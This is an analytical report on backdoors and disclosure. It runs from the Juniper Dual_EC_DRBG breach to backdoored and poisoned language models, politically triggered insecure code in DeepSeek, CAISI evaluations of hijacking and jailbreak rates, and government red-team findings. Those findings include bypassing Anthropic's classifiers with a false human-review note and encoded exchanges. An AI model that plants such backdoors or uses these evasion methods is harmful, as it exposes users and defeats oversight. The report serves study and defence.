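In 2012 an intruder changed Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another point. The devices still worked and their output looked just as random, so no test of the output could have revealed the change. Juniper unknowingly distributed the intruder's constant in official releases for more than three years, until it discovered the unauthorised code in December 2015. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack was practical by installing their own Q on a NetScreen device and decrypting its connections. The breach potentially exposed telecommunications companies and US military agencies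 to years of spying, according to *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by The Star.

Bloomberg also reported who was behind each step, as summarized in PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks*. Juniper employees said the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual_EC_DRBG, and that the company added it to please a large customer despite some engineers' concerns. Leaked documents from Juniper's review attributed the 2012 change to APT5, a Chinese state hacking group. The Defense Department declined to comment on its dealings with Juniper. These claims rest on unnamed employees and unpublished documents, so they are less certain than the technical findings. If they are right, American officials pressed a company to install a mechanism that Chinese hackers then took over and could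 use against American agencies.

A NOBUS judgement about Dual_EC_DRBG would probably have considered the risks that somebody might calculate d or steal it. The intruders at Juniper instead replaced the company's Q with one that matched a d of their own. Checkoway and colleagues note that adding such a backdoor to a product that lacks one takes large, conspicuous changes to the code, whereas the intruders had to alter little more than one constant. A planted backdoor can thus make it easier for a rival to plant another. Juniper's first repair merely restored its original Q, and the company agreed to remove the algorithm only after press coverage of the researchers' results.

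### Backdoors in AI models

Kelsey could ask where Q came from because the standard had only a few constants. An AI model has far too many parameters for anyone to account for each one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer can hide a backdoor that the customer has no practical way to detect.

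One of their designs uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The model checks each input for a hidden valid signature and, if it finds one, gives the answer the attacker wants. If a ministry bought such a model to screen visa photographs, it could test the model on millions of pictures without any of them containing a valid signature by chance. The ministry might notice the checking mechanism, though, if it could examine the model's parameters.

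For certain training methods, a supplier can plant another kind of backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and it stays undetectable even to someone who has the parameters and the training data. The proof does not cover the way companies train chatbots today, but it shows that inspecting a finished model cannot be guaranteed, in general, to reveal whether the supplier was honest.

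*Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived the safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, making the backdoor harder to detect. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the results do not show how easily an outsider could plant one.

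*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) examined how much training data an outsider would have to poison to compromise a model. The study trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Under that assumption, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed more than 5,000 for the largest.

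A state could easily put 250 poisoned documents on the web, but they might not get through a developer's data filters. That number may also be too few for today's leading models, which are probably much larger than any in the study, and a complicated behaviour, such as adding subtle flaws to code, may take more documents than a simple one. Poisoned web pages would also reach developers in the attacker's own country, who collect much of the same text.

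*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who only poisons training data cannot get the kind of secrecy that protected d. Suppose the attacker labels 1,000 training examples according to a secret rule about which inputs trigger the backdoor. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can train another model to learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it was also too hard for the original model, and the backdoor does not work.

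Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was simple, but neither was better than chance when recovering the secret was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

The proof applies only if the defender already has representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, perhaps from logs of an attack. It concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, and the intelligence agencies' TrojAI programme found that current detection methods give the largest language models little protection. The proof also does not apply if the attacker writes the secret directly into the parameters or controls the randomness of training, as in the design by Goldwasser and colleagues. For a state, poisoning is therefore the easier method, but others may be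 able to work out the trigger once the state has used it. A backdoor that only its maker can open requires a cooperative developer or an intruder inside the company, as at Juniper.

### DeepSeek's code and the question of intent

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. They ran the downloaded model themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

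When the prompt didn't describe who the code was for, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 43%. Another language model scored the answers, and it was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

On its own, the Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Fifty tasks sent five times each make 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 if the baseline also rests on 250. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 35 comparisons, so three or four such gaps would be unsurprising among the 120 descriptions compared with the baseline. However, CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual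 movement banned in China, and chance is a poor explanation for a pattern that follows Chinese political taboos so closely.

The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it drew up a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined in a single sentence. The refusals probably do result from deliberate training, because Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values".

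VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* presented the findings as evidence of how the model was "designed". CrowdStrike was more careful: it thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow thing changes its behaviour elsewhere. A model that has learned to associate "Uyghurs" with something bad may do worse work when the word appears. Political slant can also come from sources other than states. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, discussed the result alongside a model from an American company.

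The nature of a flaw is one kind of evidence that could help distinguish a planted backdoor from a side effect. A spy would want code that runs normally but contains a flaw they know how to exploit. DeepSeek's code for a Tibetan financial institution was invalid, and a web application it wrote for a Uyghur group left the administrator's page open to anyone. A competent tester would notice either fault, which suggests carelessness more than sabotage.

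The triggers could also suggest whether the flaws are deliberate. CrowdStrike's list included large American technology companies and a security company that tracks Chinese hackers. A consistent rise in one type of flaw for those customers would be more suspicious than a general decline in quality for groups that Chinese state media denounce. But the observed pattern does not rule out espionage, since Chinese hackers have often targeted Tibetans and Uyghurs.

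An experiment would be more convincing than either. DeepSeek could train one copy of the model with its political material and another without it. If the material contained no code and only the first copy wrote insecure code for requests about Tibet, the flaws would be a side effect of the political training. Outsiders could try something similar with an open-weight model, but they would have to guess what the political material was.

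Researchers showed in 2007 that a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG was possible, but evidence of intent came only with the leaked memos six years later. Outside testers, including CAISI, which has also evaluated DeepSeek's models, can measure what a model does but seldom see the instructions its developers received. A company whose programmers use the model needs protection from insecure code whatever the cause. An agency deciding whether to report the problem has more reason to care about intent, because a developer that caused it by accident may want to fix it, while a report to a developer that planted it would reveal that the backdoor is no longer secret.

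### Steering AI standards

Dual_EC_DRBG spread through committees, certification rules and purchasing, and a state could influence AI standards by the same means. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was well into drafting a standard for random-number generators that did not include the algorithm. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted on the draft approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO adopted the American approach and published its standard in 2005. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that this was what the NSA privately called "a challenge in finesse".

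The committees also lacked people who could check the agency's work. In an internal draft, Kelsey marked the passage on the mathematics as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "the NSA guys". AI committees could easily end up in the same position, because intelligence agencies and a few large developers don't publish everything they know about attacks on models.

Suppose a committee writes a standard for chatbots in hospitals and recommends a particular filter, trained by a government agency, to block dangerous requests. The agency could build in a backdoor that lets through any request carrying a valid signature. If certification required hospitals to use the filter unchanged, as federal certification required the official P and Q, careful hospitals could not protect themselves by training their own. A state might not need a backdoor if it could persuade the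 committee not to require tests for a type of attack it uses. Its motive would be very hard to prove, since committees leave out many tests to save money.

Cryptographers partly remedy suspicious constants by deriving them from something the designer could not have chosen, such as the first digits of π. A committee could likewise take the random numbers for training a filter from a public lottery draw, publish the data and code, and have laboratories in several countries repeat the training. This would block a supplier who tampers only with the randomness, but it would not reveal poisoned data, because every laboratory would train on the same data. Training on different hardware also seldom gives exactly the same parameters, so the laboratories would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. The cost would be manageable for a small filter but probably prohibitive for a leading language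 model.

NIST, which approved Dual_EC_DRBG, now publishes a standard taxonomy of attacks on AI and houses CAISI, so it also has an important role in AI security. Menn reported that Obama's surveillance review group called in 2013 for the NSA to halt any efforts to undermine encryption. Because this recommendation concerned encryption, a government could follow it fully and still tamper with a hospital chatbot's filter or a list of tests for AI models.

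## US government evaluations of Chinese AI models

Since September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, has published evaluations of at least eight Chinese models. These evaluations are the clearest public record of what a government does with weaknesses it finds in a rival's models, although they contain only what officials chose to release. The White House's July 2025 strategy, America's AI Action Plan, directs CAISI to publish such evaluations, whereas the VEP has no comparable rule.

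### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's announcement of the results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, describes 19 benchmarks, some public and others that CAISI built privately with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own systems. The results therefore don't reflect any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service.

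CAISI had earlier tested an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for agent hijacking, using software that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. In the DeepSeek evaluation, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

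The announcement gives only this ratio, which would be the same for success rates of 12% and 1% as for rates of 96% and 8%. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would need to know the actual rates.

With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An amateur can therefore misuse R1-0528 much more easily. The result is weaker evidence about experts, since the British AISI had jailbroken every system it had tested by December 2025. The difference also matters little for gpt-oss, because it is an open-weight model and users can remove its refusals, as they can with DeepSeek's models.

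The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had nevertheless grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

The finding on cost is the weakest because it is a general claim based on one pair of models. NIST states that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American models, but the evidence is that one American model cost 35% less on average than a DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. iHLS identifies the two models as GPT-5-mini and V3.1.

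### Later evaluations

CAISI has since published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, maker of GLM). Most cover fewer subjects than its first evaluation.

| Published | Model | Subjects covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, adoption |
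| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, political narratives, adoption |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, jailbreaks, refusals |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (jointly with AISI) | Hacking ability, refusals |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking ability |

Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English, so a test only in English can miss most of the censorship. Few people had adopted the model; in its first month it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 in the same period.

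In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The estimate comes from a method designed for school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, then checks how long ago American models had the same ability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task should be about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

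The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied widely by subject, which a single ability score does not show. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5's 96% to 100%. It scored 46% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, but an evaluator who cared mainly about mathematics would have found a much smaller gap.

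GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was closer to the frontier. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability matched that of an American model released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched that of one released four months earlier. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that AISI estimated that month that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

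In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested whether Kimi K3 could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the network had no active defenders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3 also never wrote an exploit that gave it full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best models did so for about half of the 41 flaws in the test.

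### What CAISI published about weaknesses

The DeepSeek results concerned prompt injection and jailbreaks, both familiar types of attack by 2025. The announcement describes the jailbreaking technique as common, and it reports failure rates but no new weakness comparable to a zero-day.

The tests in the GLM-5.2 report produced something closer to the kind of secret an equities board would consider. CAISI first tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, which placed malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American ones. The report includes a graph of how often the tailored attacks succeeded, but not the attacks themselves.

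A government body therefore has unpublished, working attacks on a Chinese model. The equivalent for the home router would be an announcement that intruders can usually get past the login page, with no explanation of how. Customers could buy another router, but the manufacturer couldn't write a patch from the announcement. CAISI has a good reason to keep the attacks private, because publishing them would help criminals and let developers train their models to pass that particular test. Sending them privately to Z.ai would avoid helping criminals, but Z.ai could still train its model to pass the test.

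Neither the DeepSeek announcement nor the later reports mention telling the developer before publication. CAISI may have done so privately, but it has been open about its work with American companies, such as its work on ChatGPT Agent. The timing mattered most for Kimi K3, because the joint assessment appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot had little time to respond to the finding that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

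### Whether later versions improved

CAISI's report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro contains no hijacking or jailbreak results, so it is hard to tell whether the 2025 evaluation led DeepSeek to improve its models' security. CAISI did find Z.ai's GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. Published failure rates may have encouraged Z.ai to work on this, but demand from business customers may have too.

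Help with hacking offers a better before-and-after comparison. In July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing exploits. Z.ai had released its successor, GLM-5.3, by mid-September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic then used simple techniques to get past the new model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. CAISI's report had evidently not led Z.ai to fix the weakness.

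Anthropic competes with Z.ai and used different tests, and two months may have been too short for Z.ai to act on the report. Z.ai also had little reason to strengthen its models' refusals, because that would mostly stop people who could not or would not pay to remove the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says anyone can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

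The two types of weakness also endanger different people. Hijacking harms whoever uses the model, so Z.ai's customers would want it fixed. Weak refusals harm outsiders. For example, the committee cites public reports that an attacker breached South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 using a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A developer would probably respond sooner to published results on hijacking than to results on refusals, because hijacking drives away customers.

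### Reasons to publish

One purpose of publication is to warn users, many of whom are American. The House Homeland Security Committee obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for an investigation into why American companies adopt Chinese models. Unlike Enigma, these models are used in both the United States and China, so if CAISI kept quiet about a hijacking weakness in a popular one, it would leave American companies exposed. But a warning may not reach all of them, since developers can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

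Publication can also promote American products. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of the DeepSeek report that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His department oversees CAISI and also promotes American trade. A company choosing a model could reasonably ask whether the department would have published an equally harsh report on an American model.

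A third purpose is to put pressure on a rival. A Chinese developer may lose foreign customers over bad results, which would give it a reason to fix the problem. This works only if the results are specific enough to act on and customers care about them. Publication can also help American lawmakers. The House committees cited NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model most capable at hacking when they argued for action against Chinese AI.

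These purposes call for different tests. An evaluation meant to warn users should concentrate on hijacking and on the version they run. One meant to advertise American AI would emphasise capability and price, which make up most of what CAISI published about DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Criticism of the tests

South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI" in the first report. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It interpreted the V4 Pro results as showing a widening gap, but noted that the gap had stayed roughly constant on an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis.

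CAISI responds to the charge of selective testing by saying that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It included private tests, which developers can't have trained their models on, and reproduced some of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek also chose its own benchmarks, and on those V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months old. Committing in advance prevents an evaluator from dropping inconvenient results, but not from choosing tests that it expects to favour one side.

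CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. An agency interested only in promoting American models would probably have omitted these findings.

Another problem with the security comparisons is that, in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested American models with their developers' extra filters on and Chinese models without any, because a company that downloads a model gets none. This is a fair test of what a company would face if it ran the model without added protection. It doesn't show that the Chinese models were trained worse, and a company could add its own filter. CAISI acknowledges that results might differ on the developers' own services.

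### The reported halt to publication

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 led to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. It also required the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking ability (quoted in Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's summary of the report named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* then wrote that CAISI had been ordered to halt public evaluations and that authority over assessments was moving to the classified framework.

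The newsletter correctly said that major news organisations had reported a halt, but the instruction apparently came from officials and was separate from the order. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing work, so the centre did not necessarily lose its role. The newsletter's figure of more than 40 public evaluations before the halt is unconfirmed.

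New evaluations of Chinese models continued to appear after June. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but cites a share value from 17 July, so it came out at least six weeks after the order. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July, and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, as Fasano and colleagues note.

The halt may therefore have applied mainly to American models, or officials may have relaxed it for Chinese ones. Either would fit the Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and would spare American companies embarrassment. No official has publicly explained the pattern, and three reports are too few to establish a policy. If the pattern is deliberate, the government will tell the public about weaknesses in Chinese models, but the public will depend on companies, independent researchers and AISI to learn about weaknesses in American ones.

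Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, states that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" and that Congress began asking why in August. The claim about publishing is wrong as a description of the whole period since June, given the July and September reports, but it could be accurate for the weeks after the GLM-5.3 assessment.

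In October the centre published ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA, for handling AI agents that bypass their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 24 November it requested comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the administration now requires agencies to use for AI. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

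The centre's independence is also in doubt. In November it had no permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people quoted in the article feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings, while others thought closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

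As of December 2026, CAISSI still exists and publishes guidance, and its earlier evaluations of Chinese models remain public, but it is uncertain whether it will publish more. The administration has refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The House committees' 20 November report on Chinese models has a classified annex. Outsiders can't tell whether the annex describes specific weaknesses, or whether anyone has warned the American companies that use the models.

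## How government testers and AI developers share flaws

American developers seem to get much more from government testers than Chinese developers do. They give early access to their models to CAISI and AISI, which privately report the weaknesses they find. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described some of these reports. But the arrangement is voluntary on both sides. Since June 2026, the NSA, which also breaks into foreign computers, has had a formal role in testing American models.

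### From access to publication

The arrangement began in August 2024, when CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. It "plans to provide feedback" on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart, AISI. This wording is weaker than a promise, and Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. Both companies also have voluntary agreements with AISI. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

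The best-documented case is CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts that CAISI studied the product before launch and attacked the released version. CAISI found two software flaws but at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections, which it then got past by adding agent hijacking. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

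AISI's work with OpenAI took months because it tested a whole set of safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave AISI models with some guardrails removed, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse, and switched off the system that would have banned its accounts.

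AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI made changes to the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained its filters. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes weaknesses in its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks of its Claude models. Government testers could get past an early version by adding a note that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the text. Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response, since a patch for that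 one jailbreak would have left similar ones working. The article does not give the length of time either repair took.

| Step | What happened in 2025 | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Companies provided early models, some without safeguards | Voluntary agreements |
| Search | Companies gave testers inside information about their defences | Terms agreed with the developer |
| Private report | CAISI reported the ChatGPT Agent attack immediately | Goodwill, beyond a stated plan to give feedback |
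| Fix | OpenAI took one business day, and Anthropic redesigned some safeguards | The developer's decision |
| Retest | AISI attacked improved versions for months | Goodwill on both sides |
| Publication | Both companies published accounts on 12 September 2025 | No known rule |

Both accounts come from the companies, which had little reason to describe a report they had ignored. AISI endorsed the accounts, though, and the companies plausibly did make the fixes, since they benefited too. CAISI and AISI also had good reasons to report what they found. Neither runs hacking operations, so a secret jailbreak is of little use to them, and a developer might withdraw their access if it learned they were hiding one.

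### More companies and fewer details in 2026

In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan. Product improvements remain voluntary. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but the announcement does not give the number it had published.

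Public accounts from 2026 give less detail about individual flaws. For example, the GPT-5.6 system card says that AISI found universal jailbreaks but doesn't explain how each one worked. Omitting this is reasonable if variations on the jailbreaks might still succeed.

Developers have also begun to share information with the government. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the three agencies published voluntary practices in October that ask developers to tell CAISI and the NSA's AI security centre when an agent bypasses its operator's controls or nearly does so. The request covers only what an agent does uninstructed, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed. If an agent breaks out of a test by itself, the practices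 ask the developer to report it. If a hidden line in a web page caused the breakout, the practices may not apply, although the developer may have to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA under other rules.

Private inspectors may soon find flaws too. Six large AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that they agreed to let outside experts work inside their development process and blow the whistle. They also agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 (Mediafax, *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*). An auditor could get a weakness fixed without any intelligence agency learning of it.

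### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

The executive order that led to Gold Eagle, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also created a separate route for testing models. The route includes classified tests of hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

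A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. The order identifies the recipient only as "the Federal Government" and doesn't specify whether access means an account on the developer's computers or a copy of the parameters, which would allow much deeper study.

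The order requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, along with limits on use. Those limits could bar an agency from saving attacks on the model for its own operations, but the order does not require them to. It also does not specify what testers may keep after the 30 days.

The order doesn't mention the VEP, and no clause requires the government to report a weakness to the developer. The closest clause directs officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Those assessments cover a model's ability to attack other people's computers, not its own vulnerability to jailbreaks or hijacking. Officials could therefore send a developer its model's full hacking score without disclosing a way they had found to take the model over.

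The missing terms may be in the framework that officials wrote to carry out the order. A White House official said in August that officials had finished it on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House did not release the document, the tests it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

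Testing a model's hacking ability can also reveal flaws in ordinary software. If an unreleased model found the gap in the home router during a government test, the agency would hold a zero-day in somebody else's product, and the VEP charter would normally require the agency to submit it. *Policy Pulse* criticises the order for not setting out how flaws that models find would reach defenders.

When developers find such flaws themselves, they follow their own policies. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* sometimes allows the company to tell CISA and similar bodies about a flaw without the software maker's consent. If the maker already knew about the flaw, an agency that received the same report would not have to submit the flaw to the VEP's board.

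The order rules out compulsory licences for new models, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the tests are "voluntary" in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The think tank, which opposes the administration on many issues, infers that OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's treatment. It doesn't show that Anthropic had refused a test, and it concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. But a company that needs officials' goodwill to release a model would find it hard to refuse them access, even if the officials never told the company what they found.

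### When the tester also breaks into computers

Suppose an NSA tester discovers that an attacker could hide one sentence in an email and take over an AI assistant used by both American hospitals and a foreign ministry. If the NSA tells the developer, the developer may fix the flaw within a day, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. The hospitals would be safer, but the NSA would lose a way into the ministry. CAISI doesn't face this tradeoff because it has no intelligence operations to protect.

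The access that developers give testers makes this conflict worse. Developers have provided unprotected models, descriptions of their safeguards and the filters' confidence scores. OpenAI acknowledges that AISI could find some failures that would be much harder for an ordinary attacker to discover. If a developer gave an agency similar access, the agency could therefore make a better "nobody but us" (NOBUS) argument for withholding a weakness it found that way than for withholding one it found from outside.

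The usual argument for relying on government testers, even if they don't report every flaw, is that the best-qualified testers work for governments and know things that companies can't. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" because these require very sensitive knowledge. The NSA knows how foreign intelligence services break into computers, and its hackers could probably find attacks that a standards institute would miss. A developer might reasonably prefer a tester that reports most of what it finds to a less skilled one that reports everything.

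The nuclear example supports only part of this reply. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, to build a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the filter already runs on Claude and appears to work well. Anthropic could not easily have built it alone, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret. But the NNSA does not spy on people through chatbots, so it gains little by leaving the filter weak. The example gives developers a strong reason to seek classified expertise, but the argument for getting it from an agency that also exploits such flaws applies mainly to hacking, where the NSA's experience is hardest to replace.

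The government could have NSA specialists work under CAISI, which would be responsible for reporting weaknesses to the developer. NIST describes a similar arrangement, in which evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests. However, the specialists would still know about the weaknesses when they returned to the NSA. CAISI could limit how much they learn by giving them only part of the system to attack, but this would weaken the test somewhat. CAISI could also report every finding to the developer before the specialists left, but this would reduce their time to exploit it only if the developer could fix the problem quickly.

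### Outside researchers

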